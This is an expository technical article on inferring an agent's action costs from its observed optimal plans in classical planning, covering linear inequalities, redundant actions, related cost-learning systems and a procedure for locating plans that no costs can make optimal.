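# Inferring an agent's action costs from its optimal plans, and testing whether the learned costs reproduce its behaviour

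## Plans, costs and what is to be inferred

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that finds sequences of actions leading from a given situation to a desired one. A program that does this, called a planner, needs a description of what each action does. To find a good sequence and not merely one that works, it also needs to know the cost of each action, which a person normally specifies in advance. In the reverse problem, an observer watches an agent, such as a driver, carry out complete plans. The observer knows what every action does and assumes that the agent always chose the lowest-cost way to its goal, but does not know the cost of any action or plan. The task is to find action costs under which the agent's plans really are the lowest-cost ones.

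Morales, Pozanco and colleagues (2024) formulated the problem this way in *On Learning Action Costs from Input Plans*. They use classical planning, where each action has exactly one possible outcome and the planner knows the starting situation in full.

### Planning tasks and a small road map

A state is the set of facts that hold at a given moment. An action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can take it, and effects, which make some facts true and others false. A planning task consists of the available actions, an initial state and a goal, which is a set of facts the agent wants to hold at the end. A plan for that task is a sequence of actions that the agent can carry out from the initial state and that ends with the goal satisfied. A cost function gives each action a number, and the cost of a plan is the sum of its actions' costs. A plan is optimal if no other plan for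 the same task costs less, so a task can have several optimal plans.

A map with four places and five one-way roads is enough to show most of what can happen. Each road is an action with a cost that the driver knows but the observer does not.

| Road | Hidden cost |
|---|---|
| A–B | 1 |
| B–C | 1 |
| A–C | 3 |
| B–D | 4 |
| C–D | 1 |

The observer records a single trip. The driver starts at A, wants to reach C, and goes A–B–C. The only other route is the direct road A–C, because the other road out of B leads to D and no road leaves D. The driver's route costs 1 + 1 = 2 and the direct road costs 3, so the observed plan is optimal by one unit.

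The observer has the map and the route, but not the right-hand column. The route still shows that the costs cannot all be equal, because the driver chose a plan with two actions over a plan with one. If every road cost 1, the direct road would cost 1 and the driver's route would cost 2. A–C must therefore have a high cost compared with the two roads the driver took.

### The same definitions in notation

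Morales and colleagues write a planning task as a tuple

P = ⟨F, A, I, G, C⟩,

in a standard notation for planning problems known as STRIPS. F is the set of all facts that could be true (planners call them fluents), A is the set of actions, I is the initial state, G is the goal and C is the cost function. A state s is a subset of F. On the map, F contains four facts, at-A, at-B, at-C and at-D, and for the observed trip I = {at-A} and G = {at-C}.

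Each action a comes with three sets of facts and a cost c(a). The agent can apply a in state s if PRE(a), the preconditions, is a subset of s. The result is

γ(s, a) = (s \ DEL(a)) ∪ ADD(a),

which means: take the old state, remove the facts that the action makes false, then put in the facts that it makes true. For the road A–B, PRE is {at-A}, DEL is {at-A} and ADD is {at-B}. Applying it to {at-A} empties the state and then adds at-B, so the car is at B and nowhere else.

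Write π = (a₁, …, aₙ) for a sequence of actions and Γ(I, π) for the state that it leads to from I. The sequence is a plan if G ⊆ Γ(I, π), and its cost is

c(π) = c(a₁) + … + c(aₙ).

A sequence is simple if it never visits the same state twice. Π(P) is the set of all simple plans for P, and Π^π is that set with π itself taken out, in other words the alternative plans. Then π is optimal when

c(π) ≤ c(π′) for every π′ in Π^π.

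For the driver, Π^π has one member, the direct road, and under the hidden costs the condition reads 2 ≤ 3.

Morales and colleagues require every cost to be a whole number of at least 1. Because every cost is positive, the observer can safely consider only simple plans, which never visit the same state twice. If a plan returns to a state, the agent could cut out the loop and still reach the goal at a lower total cost, so a plan with a loop is never optimal. A task with finitely many states has finitely many simple plans, so the observer has a finite list of alternatives to compare against, though the list can be very long. The whole-number requirement is not very restrictive, because costs can be rescaled. An observer who thinks that two roads take 1.5 and 2 minutes can enter 3 and 4, and the ranking of plans stays the same as long as every other cost is doubled too.

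### The cost function learning task

With one trip on one map there is little to learn from. The general problem allows many. Morales and colleagues define a cost function learning task as a pair

CFL = ⟨T, M⟩,

where T = (P₁, …, Pₙ) is a sequence of planning tasks and M = (π₁, …, πₙ) is a sequence of simple plans, with each πᵢ solving the matching Pᵢ. The tasks share the same facts F and the same actions A, and their cost function starts out empty. They may differ in where the agent starts and what it wants. A solution is one cost function C, common to all the tasks. The driver's trip is the smallest possible case, with n = 1.

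For a navigation service, this means one street map and many trips between different places. As Morales and colleagues point out, the assumption of shared facts and actions holds as long as no new roads are built. The definition also requires a common cost function, because if the observer could pick new costs for every trip, nothing learned from one would apply to another. Since A–B must cost the same on every journey, a trip from A to C provides information about other journeys that use A–B. Two observed plans can also conflict, with one favouring a higher cost for an action and the other a lower cost, and in some cases no cost function makes every observed plan optimal.

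Morales and colleagues deliberately left the definition open about which cost function counts as a good answer, because different uses need different kinds of solution.

### What costs add to a model

The effects of actions determine which plans work, and their costs determine which of those plans the agent prefers. Morales and colleagues call these two properties of a plan validity and quality, and observe that most research on learning planning models from examples has dealt only with validity. On the small map, A–B–C and A–C are both valid routes to C, so knowing more about where the roads lead would not explain why the driver avoided the direct one.

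Morales and colleagues use route guidance as their first motivating case. A navigation tool can easily produce valid routes, since taking an exit moves the car in a known way. But it has to assume something about cost, for example that driving time grows with distance, and they propose to refine that assumption with the routes that users actually drive. Driving time is itself hard to specify in advance. Mandi, Foschini and colleagues use it as an example of this difficulty in *Decision-Focused Learning to Predict Action Costs for Planning*, because the time needed to travel through a road segment depends on many factors, including the weather.

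There is good evidence that predicted driving time alone does not explain which routes drivers take. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023), a team at Google learned costs for a worldwide road network from 110 million recorded trips and tested them on 10 million trips from other dates. A predicted route counted as correct only if it matched the driver's route exactly. The route with the shortest predicted driving time was correct for about 39% of driving trips. Adding hand-tuned penalties for features such as U-turns and unpaved roads raised this to about 43%, and the learned costs reached just under 50%.

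The gain from 39% to 50% may overstate how much driving reflects taste rather than speed. The Google team estimated driving times from historical traffic, so some drivers may have known a faster route than the one the model rated fastest. In one of the team's own examples, from Nottingham, the map data wrongly marked a road as private because it has a gate, which nobody closes, so the road carried a high cost. Drivers used it anyway, and the learned model gave the gated stretch a large bonus that cancelled the error. The resulting costs predict routes better, but this bonus corrects the map and does not reflect a liking for the gate itself.

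In personal financial planning, the second motivating case, costs represent likelihood rather than time or money. *Combining Heuristic Search and Linear Programming to Compute Realistic Financial Plans* (Pozanco, Papasotiriou and colleagues, 2023) describes a planner that tells a user how to reach a savings goal, such as a balance of at least $2,000 in four months. Each month, the user can leave each source of income and each type of spending unchanged or change it by up to 10%. Each choice has a likelihood between 0 and 1, which reflects how feasible it is for that user. For example, leaving job income unchanged has a likelihood of 1, while cutting health spending by 10% has a likelihood close to 0. A month's likelihood is the product of the likelihoods of its choices, and the best plan is the one with the highest product over all its months.

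Planners usually minimise sums, so Pozanco and colleagues convert the likelihood of each monthly step into a cost:

cost = 1 − ln(likelihood).

A step that the user will certainly take costs 1, a step with a likelihood of 0.5 costs about 1.69, and one with a likelihood of 0.1 costs about 3.30. Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying likelihoods, so among plans with the same number of steps, the one with the lowest total cost is also the most likely. This can fail when plans have different numbers of steps. For example, two certain steps cost 2 in total, more than a single step with a likelihood of 0.5, even though the two-step plan is more likely. The finance planner doesn't have this problem because each step lasts one month and the goal specifies the month, so all competing plans have the same length.

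Domain experts provided the likelihoods in the experiments of Pozanco and colleagues, who write that likelihoods can otherwise be "given or inferred from data" but don't specify a method. Morales and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the finance planner, propose filling this gap with cost learning, which would involve collecting plans that show how people really save and spend and finding costs that make those plans optimal. It also helps here to learn costs without knowing each plan's total. A navigation service can time a trip, but a bank statement doesn't show the total cost of a savings plan when cost represents reluctance. Neither navigation nor savings has yet been used as a test case, as Morales and colleagues ran their experiments on four benchmark planning domains with generated problems.

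### Rewards, policies and inverse reinforcement learning

Most work on inferring what an agent wants from what it does uses the related vocabulary of Markov decision processes. A Markov decision process is a model of repeated choice in which the next state depends, possibly by chance, on the current state and the action taken there. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes the model as having states, actions, a probability p(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward function r(s, a) for taking that action, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule that gives, for every state, the action to take or the probability of taking each one. The agent wants the policy with the highest expected total of discounted rewards. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng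 and Russell, 2000) defined inverse reinforcement learning as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Ng and Russell also recognised the main difficulty, that a large set of reward functions fits the same behaviour.

A cost is a negative reward, so in the small map taking A–B earns a reward of −1. Each road always leads to the same place, and the trip ends at the destination. The Google team models its road network in much the same way, with no discounting. A plan still differs from a policy, because the driver's plan lists only the two roads for one trip, whereas a policy would also specify an action at D, where this driver has never been.

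### Fitting the observed plans and predicting new ones

Suppose an observer of the small map proposes that A–C costs 2 and every other road costs 1. A–B–C and the direct road then both cost 2. A plan that ties for the lowest cost is still optimal, so the driver's choice is optimal under the proposed costs, and the proposal fits everything the observer has seen.

The observer's proposed costs reproduce the one known plan but give the wrong route for a trip from A to D. Under these costs, the best route is A–B–D, which costs 2, while A–B–C–D and A–C–D each cost 3. Under the hidden costs, A–B–D costs 5, A–C–D costs 4 and A–B–C–D costs 3, so the driver would take A–B–C–D.

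The observed trip put no limit on the cost of B–D or C–D. Morales and colleagues note that whether a plan is optimal depends only on the costs of actions in that plan or its alternatives, and neither road occurs in any plan from A to C. The observer still had to assign each road a cost, and the one it gave B–D happened to be wrong.

A learned cost function should therefore be tested on whether it makes the observed plans optimal and on whether it leads a planner to the plans the agent would choose on tasks the observer has not seen. Passing one test does not guarantee passing the other. The same problem arises with rewards. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) starts from the fact that even complete knowledge of an agent's policy leaves a set of rewards that explain it, and that these rewards can lead to different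 behaviour once the environment changes.

Researchers usually infer preferences to predict what people will do in conditions that nobody has observed. An observer who only needed to fit the observed plans could store them and skip the costs. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars heavily and changed the rate so little that past data could not show what a lower tax would do. Economists estimated car owners' preferences from their behaviour under the high tax, then computed what the same owners would do under other rates. Morales and colleagues similarly want their learned model of action costs to generate new plans that resemble the observed ones. But their experiments measure fit, because they solve the original tasks again under the learned costs and count how many of the observed plans are optimal.

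## Deciding what information the plans must carry

The observer of the small map has one route and the assumption that the driver picked the cheapest way to C. Some earlier planning systems learned action costs from plans that each came with a total cost. In *Domain Model Acquisition in Domains with Action Costs*, Gregory and Lindsay (2016) thought it reasonable that "some knowledge of plan cost must be known" before anyone could work out what single actions cost. Morales and colleagues don't use totals, so their observer learns which plans cost more than others, but not how much any plan or action costs.

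### Plans labelled with their total cost

Gregory and Lindsay's system, NLOCM, extends the LOCM family of programs, which work out the preconditions and effects of actions from recorded action sequences alone. NLOCM also needs the total cost of each sequence. It gives each distinct action a whole-number variable for its cost and writes one equation per plan, setting the sum of the variables for the plan's actions equal to the plan's total cost. A constraint solver, a program that searches for values meeting a set of conditions, then looks for costs that satisfy all the equations.

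The equations alone are rarely enough to determine the action costs. One of Gregory and Lindsay's example plans comes from Transport, a benchmark delivery problem, and has a total cost of 151. Truck 2 picks up two packages at location 6 and drives to location 2, then truck 1 picks up a package at location 6 and makes the same drive. Planners treat the same action applied to different objects as separate actions, so the plan gives one equation with five unknown costs. More than 20 million combinations of whole numbers satisfy it.

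NLOCM reduces the number of unknowns with templates. A template is a hypothesis about which parameters of an action affect its cost. Driving has four parameters (the truck, the start, the destination and the truck's capacity), which makes 16 possible templates, counting the one where no parameter matters. If the cost of driving depends only on the start and the destination, both drives in the example share one cost, d. If every pickup costs the same amount, p, the equation becomes

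3p + 2d = 151.

A pickup in this domain costs 1, so the drive must cost 74.

More templates make any set of totals easier to fit, so NLOCM penalises them. Each template in use adds its number of parameters plus one to a complexity score, which NLOCM minimises. The correct model of Transport scores 5, with one point each for flat pickup and drop costs and three for a driving cost that depends on two places. NLOCM first tries a flat cost for each type of action. It allows costs that vary between problems or depend on parameters only if this fails. It starts with parameters that LOCM has already found to matter, such as a truck's location, and ends with costs tied to any single parameter, such as a cost for entering a city.

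Gregory and Lindsay tested NLOCM on 37 benchmark domains, typically with 100 random walks of ten actions for each of ten problems. The chosen model had no errors in 35 of them, which is less impressive because every action costs 1 in most of these domains. Only Transport, Elevators and Woodworking have costs that depend on parameters, and the solver found no answer for Transport with the standard data. It solved Transport and Elevators from 250 walks of four actions per problem. For Woodworking, they resorted to 1,000 plans of a single action each, where a plan's total is just the cost of its action, and the model still used more parameters than it needed.

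The other failure occurred because different action costs can produce the same totals. In one version of the card game Freecell, a hand picks up a card and then puts it down, so a random walk alternates between the two actions, and every walk of ten actions had five of each. The totals are therefore the same whether both actions cost 1 or picking up costs 0 and putting down costs 2. NLOCM selected the second set of costs, which is wrong, because it needs fewer templates. Using walks with an odd number of actions fixed the problem.

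*Learning cost action planning models with perfect precision via constraint propagation* (Garrido, 2023) describes LVCP, a system that also needs each plan's total cost. When several explanations fit the observations, NLOCM picks the simplest, whereas LVCP keeps only what must be true. From the ten-action Freecell walks, LVCP would therefore learn that a pickup and a putdown together cost 2, but not how much each costs. Garrido guarantees that everything LVCP learns is correct for both past and future observations, though it may learn less as a result. Across 20 domains, LVCP learned about as much as, or more than, two established systems, ARMS and FAMA.

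### Totals that no costs can match

Sometimes no set of action costs adds up to the recorded totals, for example when the totals are people's opinions. Hayton, Gregory and colleagues adapted NLOCM to such cases in *Best-Fit Action-Cost Domain Model Acquisition and its Application to Authorship*. They added an error variable to each plan's equation, so that the action costs plus the error equal the total, and had the solver minimise the sum of the errors.

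They first tried this on the three hard domains. With up to an hour for each search, the learned costs missed the totals by 8% to 16%. Exact costs do exist for these domains, so all of that error comes from the limits of the search and the templates. Richer templates reduced the error from 11% to 8% on the smallest set of Transport plans but made no difference on the larger sets.

Hayton and colleagues mainly applied their method to the cartoon *Scooby-Doo*, with narrative tension as the cost. Ten people each watched two episodes and moved a mouse along a scale from 0 to 100 as the tension changed, which gave four ratings for each of five episodes. The learned costs came within about 2% of the viewers' total for the first episode and about 13% for the fourth. Individual phases fitted less well. For example, the introduction of the fourth episode had a tension of 33 in the viewers' ratings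 and 102 in the model. They then used the learned costs to generate new episodes with more or less tension.

The scriptwriters were not trying to minimise tension, so an observer who assumed that each episode was an optimal plan would have learned meaningless costs. A plan's total cost does not depend on the agent's aims, so an observer can learn from it without assuming that the plan is optimal. For the same reason, NLOCM can learn from random walks, which have no aim.

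### Plans known only to be optimal

Write AB for the cost of road A–B, and so on. If the driver's trip on the small map comes with its total of 2, the observer knows that

AB + BC = 2.

The direct road does not appear in this equation, so A–C could cost anything. If the observer knows only that the trip was optimal, then

AB + BC ≤ AC.

This constraint relates the cost of the direct road to the costs of the other two, but it doesn't determine how large any of them are. Costs of 1, 1 and 3 satisfy it, and so do 100, 100 and 300.

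If the observer knows that A–B and B–C cost 2 in total and that the driver's route is optimal, it can conclude that A–C costs at least 2. If every road costs at least 1, the observer can also conclude that A–B and B–C cost 1 each, but only because 2 is the smallest total that two such roads can have. A total of 5 would leave four possible splits, even if costs must be whole numbers.

A second labelled trip would narrow down the costs of the roads to D. Suppose the driver goes from A to D through B and C, for a total cost of 3. Subtracting the cost of the first trip gives a cost of 1 for C–D. The driver could have taken A–B–D instead, so that route costs at least 3, and since A–B costs 1, B–D costs at least 2. This rules out the earlier guess of 1 for B–D, which made the planner choose the wrong route. Neither trip puts an upper limit on A–C or B–D, whose hidden costs are 3 and 4.

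A driver who mistakenly takes the direct road could supply the missing cost if the record includes the trip's total. If that total is 3, then AC = 3. Without totals, an observer who assumes the trip was optimal would wrongly conclude that the direct road costs no more than the route through B.

The total must also measure whatever the agent is minimising. Suppose an observer times both routes and finds that the route through B takes 12 minutes and the direct road takes 9, yet the driver keeps going through B. From the times alone, the observer would learn accurate driving times but predict the wrong route. Assuming that the driver's route is optimal would lead to a contradiction, because 12 would have to be less than or equal to 9. That contradiction is a sign that the driver cares about something other than time. The Google Maps results suggest that such drivers may be common.

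Total costs are available when something measures the whole plan, such as a clock, a fuel gauge or an invoice, but the savings plans have no such measure. Relying on optimality removes the need for a measuring device, but requires a capable agent and a full list of its alternatives. The inequality for the small map, for example, depends on knowing that the direct road exists, whereas NLOCM's equations contain only the recorded actions.

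It is also often impractical to check whether hand-written example plans are optimal, especially when actions have different costs (Lindsay, 2021, *Reuniting the LOCM Family*). When an agent carried out the plans for its own purposes, the observer usually cannot check and has to assume they are optimal.

### Known action costs and simulated partners

An observer may have more than totals. Mandi and colleagues assume a history in which the true cost of every action is known, together with features of the situation such as the weather or the time of day. The task is then to predict costs under new conditions. The usual method trains a model to minimise the squared error of its predictions. Mandi and colleagues train it to minimise regret, which is how much more the chosen plan really costs than the best plan available:

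regret = C·π\*(Ĉ) − C·π\*(C).

C lists the true action costs, Ĉ lists the predicted costs, and π\* counts how often each action occurs in the optimal plan for the given costs.

The two measures can rank predictions differently. Suppose a model correctly predicts the cost of every road on the small map except A–C, which costs 3. If it predicts 10 for A–C, the squared error is 49, but the planner still goes through B, so the regret is 0. If it predicts 1.9, the squared error is only 1.21, but the planner takes the direct road, so the regret is 1.

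Regret is hard to train on because a small change in predicted costs usually leaves the plan unchanged and occasionally replaces it with another. Mandi and colleagues therefore minimise a smoother upper bound on it. In tests with artificially generated costs, this reduced average regret from 12.6% to 9.4% of the optimal cost on a ten-by-ten grid, and from 7.7% to 5.1% on one Transport problem. It made little difference on one problem about Mars rovers (4.2% against 4.0%). The method calls a planner repeatedly, so training on larger problems took one to three hours, compared with under six minutes for squared error.

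At the other extreme, the observer may have no recorded plans. In *Adaptive Human-Robot Collaboration*, Izquierdo-Badiola, Alenyà and Rizzo wanted a robot to divide tasks sensibly with a human partner. Good data on such partnerships are scarce, so they wrote a simulator that estimates a person's chance of succeeding at an action from five traits, such as strength and focus. A search program proposes action costs, a planner uses them to make a plan, and the simulator tests whether the plan succeeds. The program keeps the costs that score best and varies them.

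The learned costs cannot be better than the simulator. Izquierdo-Badiola and colleagues asked 40 people which actions various fictional characters would prefer, and the simulator matched 84% of their answers. This comparison tests beliefs about the characters rather than anyone's behaviour. In two examples, the learned costs ranked the actions as the simulator's success rates would suggest, but the scoring formula directly gives higher scores to costs that do so. Izquierdo-Badiola and colleagues present the result as a starting point for adjustment with real partners.

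### A checklist for learning from optimality alone

Morales and colleagues consider their assumptions mild, and they probably are for trips on a street map over a few months. Besides optimality, there are four assumptions to check. Some violations stop the process at once, but others still produce costs that fit the data.

- The plans are complete. The observer can test this by replaying each plan from its initial state. A log that contains only A–B and C–D will fail, because the car is at B when it needs to be at C. An incomplete goal is harder to spot. Morales and colleagues give the example of a block-stacking plan that begins by moving a block the goal doesn't require anyone to move. Those first moves are redundant actions, meaning that the plan still reaches its goal without them, and no cost function with positive costs can make such a plan optimal. The agent may have wasted effort,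 or it may have wanted that block moved and the observer left this out of the goal.

- The observer knows what every action does. If a driver uses a road that is missing from the map, the replay fails. If the map shows a road that is in fact closed, nothing fails: drivers avoid it, and the observer concludes that it is expensive. LOP, a program that supplies NLOCM with fixed facts such as which roads exist, draws the opposite conclusion from the same kind of evidence. As Gregory and Lindsay explain, when a learned model allows a shorter plan than the optimal one in the record, LOP infers that the model lacks a restriction. On the small map, it would suspect that nobody can drive from A to C. Optimality alone cannot distinguish an expensive action from an impossible one, so when a road comes out expensive for no obvious reason, someone should check that it is open.

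- All the tasks share the same actions. Suppose B–C opens in March, and drivers going from A to C take the direct road before then and the route through B afterwards. If the observer judges all the trips against the new map, the early trips require AC ≤ AB + BC and the later ones require AB + BC ≤ AC. The two routes must then cost exactly the same. Every trip counts as optimal, and the real difference in cost has vanished. The sign to look for is an exact tie between routes that different vehicles use, or that drivers used at different times.

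- One cost function applies to every plan. Two drivers with different tastes, or one whose tastes change, can produce the same false ties. They can also produce plans that no single cost function makes optimal together, so that the share of optimal plans falls. Morales and colleagues leave the detection of such changes to future work. An observer could learn costs separately for each driver or each month and see whether the share recovers. Smaller sets of plans are easier to fit in any case, so the fair comparison is with random groups of the same size.

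## Writing optimality as inequalities, and finding conflicts

The driver's trip from A to C gave the observer one inequality, AB + BC ≤ AC, because the trip had only one alternative. Suppose the driver also goes from A to D by way of B and C. Two other routes lead to D, so if this trip was optimal too,

AB + BC + CD ≤ AB + BD,

AB + BC + CD ≤ AC + CD.

Roads that appear on both sides cancel, leaving BC + CD ≤ BD, which is new, and AB + BC ≤ AC, which the observer already had. The new inequality rules out the earlier guess that B–C, C–D and B–D all cost 1, because that would require 2 ≤ 1.

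### One inequality for each alternative

The same method works for any planning task. Let nₐ(π) be the number of times action a occurs in plan π. For each observed plan π and each of its alternatives π′, the costs must satisfy

Σₐ nₐ(π) c(a) ≤ Σₐ nₐ(π′) c(a),

and every c(a) must be at least 1. All the observed plans share one cost function, so all their inequalities go into a single list. A cost function that satisfies the whole list makes every observed plan optimal, and Morales and colleagues call it an ideal cost function.

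Each inequality compares sums of unknown costs, so a standard linear-programming solver can either find costs that satisfy them all or prove that none exist. The solver can ignore the rule that costs are whole numbers at this stage, because the observer can scale fractional costs up to whole numbers afterwards.

The inequalities don't constrain the cost of an action that appears in none of the observed plans or their alternatives, or one that appears equally often in each plan and its alternatives, because its cost cancels. For example, if only one road leads out of the driver's street, every route uses it once, so the trips can't be used to infer its cost, even though the driver uses it every day.

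### Two plans that no costs can fit

No set of trips on the small map can conflict. If A–B, B–C and C–D cost 1 each, and A–C and B–D cost 2 each, then all routes between the same two places cost the same, so every trip is optimal. The same is true of every map where a driver who leaves a place can never get back to it. The places on such a map can be numbered so that each road leads to a higher number, and if each road costs the difference between the numbers at its ends, all routes between the same two places again cost the same. Finding costs that fit is therefore no evidence, on these maps, that the driver was minimising anything.

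Routes can only conflict if some roads form a loop. Morales and colleagues use a map with three places to prove that an ideal cost function may not exist. Roads lead from A to B, from A to C, and between B and C in both directions. One observed plan goes from A to B through C, and the other goes from A to C through B. The only alternative to each is the direct road, so

AC + CB ≤ AB,

AB + BC ≤ AC.

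Adding these and cancelling AB and AC gives

CB + BC ≤ 0,

which is impossible when every road costs at least 1.

The general proof only requires that each observed plan contains an alternative to the other. Here, the plan that goes to C through B starts with the road A–B, which is the alternative to going to B through C. Call the observed plans π₁ and π₂ and the alternatives π₁′ and π₂′. Then

c(π₁) ≤ c(π₁′) < c(π₂) ≤ c(π₂′) < c(π₁).

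The steps with ≤ hold because the observed plans are optimal, and the steps with < hold because part of a plan costs less than the whole. The chain would make c(π₁) less than itself, so no such costs exist.

Two different ways of getting from one place to another can both be optimal, so finding them in the driver's routes is not enough to establish a conflict. Any stretch of an optimal route is a cheapest way between its ends, so two different stretches between the same places must cost the same. The three-place trips include two ways of getting from A to B and two ways of getting from A to C. Either tie is possible alone, but together they would make travel between B and C free.

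This check can miss conflicts, however. Cizma and Linial (2020), in *Geodesic Geometry on Graphs*, call a set of routes consistent if any two routes that pass through the same two places follow the same roads between them. Their example of a consistent set that no positive costs can explain uses the Petersen graph, a network of ten places and fifteen two-way roads. On five of the trips, the traveller takes three roads although a two-road route exists, which gives five inequalities. Together, the five observed routes use each of the fifteen roads once, while the five shorter alternatives use ten of the roads once each. Adding the inequalities therefore leaves the other five roads with a total cost of at most 0.

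In *On the Structure of Unique Shortest Paths in Graphs*, Bodwin (2018) worked out exactly which sets of routes can all be unique shortest routes under the same costs. As Cizma and Linial describe the result, a consistent set qualifies if it avoids every pattern in a certain infinite family. An observer is probably better off giving the inequalities to a solver than checking for these patterns.

*Metric Approximations of Consistent Path Systems* (Cizma and Linial, 2026) reports that, on large networks, only a vanishingly small share of consistent sets of routes can be explained by some choice of costs without ties. So if costs do fit a large set, the fit is unlikely to be luck. But the result is about complete sets, which have a route for every pair of places, and an observer with a few dozen trips has far fewer inequalities to satisfy.

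### Allowing zero costs

If actions can cost 0, the three-place contradiction disappears. CB + BC ≤ 0 then has the solution CB = BC = 0, and the original inequalities require AB and AC to be equal. If both cost 5, each observed plan costs 5, the same as each direct road.

The observed plans are now optimal, but only because they tie with the direct roads, so a planner using these costs could choose either. In general, zero costs can resolve a conflict only by creating ties. *Strictly Metrizable Graphs are Minor-Closed* (2025) points out that if costs that include zeros make every observed route the unique cheapest one, then raising all the costs slightly gives positive costs that do the same.

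Zero costs also make loops free, so an optimal plan could send the driver back and forth between B and C a hundred times. More seriously, a cost of 0 for every action satisfies any list of inequalities, so the observer could never detect a conflict. Requiring at least one positive cost doesn't help much, because the solver could assign it to a road that none of the trips or their alternatives use.

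Very small positive costs avoid these problems but don't make the plans optimal. Suppose B–C and C–B cost 1 and the roads from A cost 100. Each observed plan then costs 101, which is 1% more than its alternative at 100. Cizma and Linial use this idea to measure how badly a set of routes conflicts. Their measure is the smallest factor α such that, under some positive costs, no route costs more than α times the cheapest route between its ends. For the three-place trips and for the Petersen routes, α can be arbitrarily close to 1.

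Other conflicts are much worse. Suppose ten towns lie on a ring road and a driver always goes the long way round between neighbouring towns. Whatever the roads cost, some trip costs at least nine times as much as the short way. Consistent routes cannot do this badly on large networks. For n places, Cizma and Linial prove that road costs can always be chosen so that each route costs at most 2√n times the cheapest route between the same places, and they construct examples where the factor must be nearly √n. They also show how to efficiently compute the smallest possible factor for a given set of routes.

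An observer who wants a small factor may choose different costs from one who wants as many optimal plans as possible. If A–B costs 2 and A–C, C–B and B–C each cost 1, the trip to B through C is optimal, but the trip to C through B costs 3, three times as much as the direct road. With the costs of 1 and 100, neither plan is optimal, but both are only slightly too expensive.

### Redundant actions

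A plan with redundant actions is impossible to fit even on its own, and the inequalities show why. In the blocks example of Morales and colleagues, block D sits on C, block B sits on A, and the goal is to have A on B. The observed plan takes D off C and puts it on the table, takes B off A and puts it on the table, then picks up A and stacks it on B. The last four actions reach the goal without the first two. When the observer compares the full plan with this shorter alternative, the four shared actions cancel, leaving

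c(take D off C) + c(put D down) ≤ 0.

Making other actions more expensive doesn't help, because the shorter plan contains no action that the longer one lacks.

Deleting one action at a time would not reveal the problem. Without the first action, there is no block to put down. Without the second, the robot arm is still holding D when it needs to take B off A. *Finding Minimal Plan Reductions Using Classical Planning* (Salerno, Fuentetaja and Seipp, 2025) gives a similar example and distinguishes two standards for a plan. A plan is well-justified if deleting any single action breaks it, and perfectly justified if deleting any group of actions breaks it. The blocks plan is well-justified but not perfectly justified.

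A program can quickly check each action on its own. According to *ACPBench* (2024), a benchmark of planning questions, it can also quickly check every pair of consecutive actions, which would catch the blocks plan. Larger or scattered groups are harder to check because the number of possible groups doubles with each action added to the plan. Salerno and colleagues call the complete check NP-complete, following work from 1992. Bachor, Dekker and Behnke (2025), in *Is This Plan Necessarily Redundant?*, point out that the 1992 proof shows it to be coNP-complete. This means that a shorter working plan is a quick proof of redundancy, but there is no known quick proof that no action can be removed.

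The complete check is nevertheless often feasible. Salerno and colleagues turn it into a planning task in which the planner goes through the original plan in order and either keeps or skips each action. They tried this on 700 plans from planning competition problems, some with thousands of actions, and found the lowest-cost shortened version of 688 within 30 minutes each. A preliminary analysis helps a great deal by quickly identifying, on average, over 85% of a plan's actions as indispensable.

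Redundant actions were common in these plans, which came from planners built for speed. They made up about 4% of actions in plans from two planners, 12% from a third and 23% from a fourth. Lists of many plans for the same task are also likely to contain redundant actions, because adding a pointless action to a good plan is an easy way to get another plan. Morales and colleagues drew their test plans from such lists, with 100 plans per problem, and give redundant actions as one reason larger sets were harder to fit.

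There can be more than one way to delete a plan's redundant actions. Salerno and colleagues describe a five-action plan that still works if the agent keeps only the first and fourth actions, or only the third, fourth and fifth. The first version is cheaper only if the first action costs less than the third and fifth together. The observer doesn't know the costs, so it is safer to flag such a plan and leave it out. Even when a plan can be shortened in only one way, the agent did not carry out the shortened plan, and the deleted actions may have served a goal that the observer overlooked.

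Bachor and colleagues show that some plans contain at least one unnecessary action, whatever the goal is and whatever the actions do. A program can quickly detect such plans from the sequence of action names alone. Correcting the observer's model of the task, for example by adding an overlooked goal, will not make such a plan optimal.

Even a perfectly justified plan may be impossible to make optimal. Suppose someone who wants a painted wall with a picture on it puts in a hook and hangs the picture, paints the wall, which means taking the picture down, and then puts the picture back on the hook. None of these three actions can be removed, because rehanging the picture requires the hook. But painting first, then putting in the hook and hanging the picture, reaches the same goal without the rehanging action. For the original plan to be optimal, rehanging would therefore have to cost 0 or less.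 A search that only deletes actions would never find this alternative, because it keeps the remaining actions in their original order.

### Finding the plans that conflict

The following procedure goes from cheap tests to more expensive ones and ends with a conflict small enough for a person to inspect.

1. Replay each plan with single actions and consecutive pairs left out, and run the complete redundancy check if time allows. Flag any plan that still reaches its goal.
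2. Write the inequalities for each remaining plan and test whether any costs satisfy them. This catches plans like the picture-hanging one. Flag those that fail.
3. Put the inequalities of all the remaining plans together and test again. If some costs satisfy them all, there is no conflict.
4. If none do, take out one plan and repeat the test. If the conflict persists, leave that plan out. If it disappears, put the plan back. After one pass through the set, the conflict needs every plan that is left.
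5. Do the same with the individual inequalities of those plans.

Suppose the observer of the three-place map also recorded a trip straight from C to B. The conflict remains when that trip is removed, so the trip stays out. Removing either of the other two trips resolves the conflict, so both go back in, and step 5 leaves the two inequalities from the proof.

In general, the observer may have to multiply some of the remaining inequalities by positive numbers before adding them, but they always combine into a sum of positive costs that is at most 0. Anyone can check such a sum without trusting the solver. Cizma and Linial wrote a program to search for networks on which no costs fit some consistent set of routes. It found eleven and produced proofs of this kind, which a reader can verify by hand.

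The procedure finds one conflict, and there may be others. The observer can set aside one of the conflicting plans and run the test again, but the choice of plan affects how many must be set aside in total. A maximal cost function is meant to make as many plans as possible optimal.

The observer may have listed only some of the alternative plans. A conflict found with a partial list remains when more alternatives are added, because they can only add inequalities. Costs that fit a partial list are provisional, since a missing alternative might have a lower total cost than an observed plan.

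### What a conflict may mean

Suppose the procedure returns the two three-place trips, to B through C and to C through B. One of them may have been a mistake, such as a missed turn. We can't tell which from these two trips alone, but we might with a larger record. If the trip to B repeatedly conflicts with plans that are consistent with each other, it is more likely to be the mistake.

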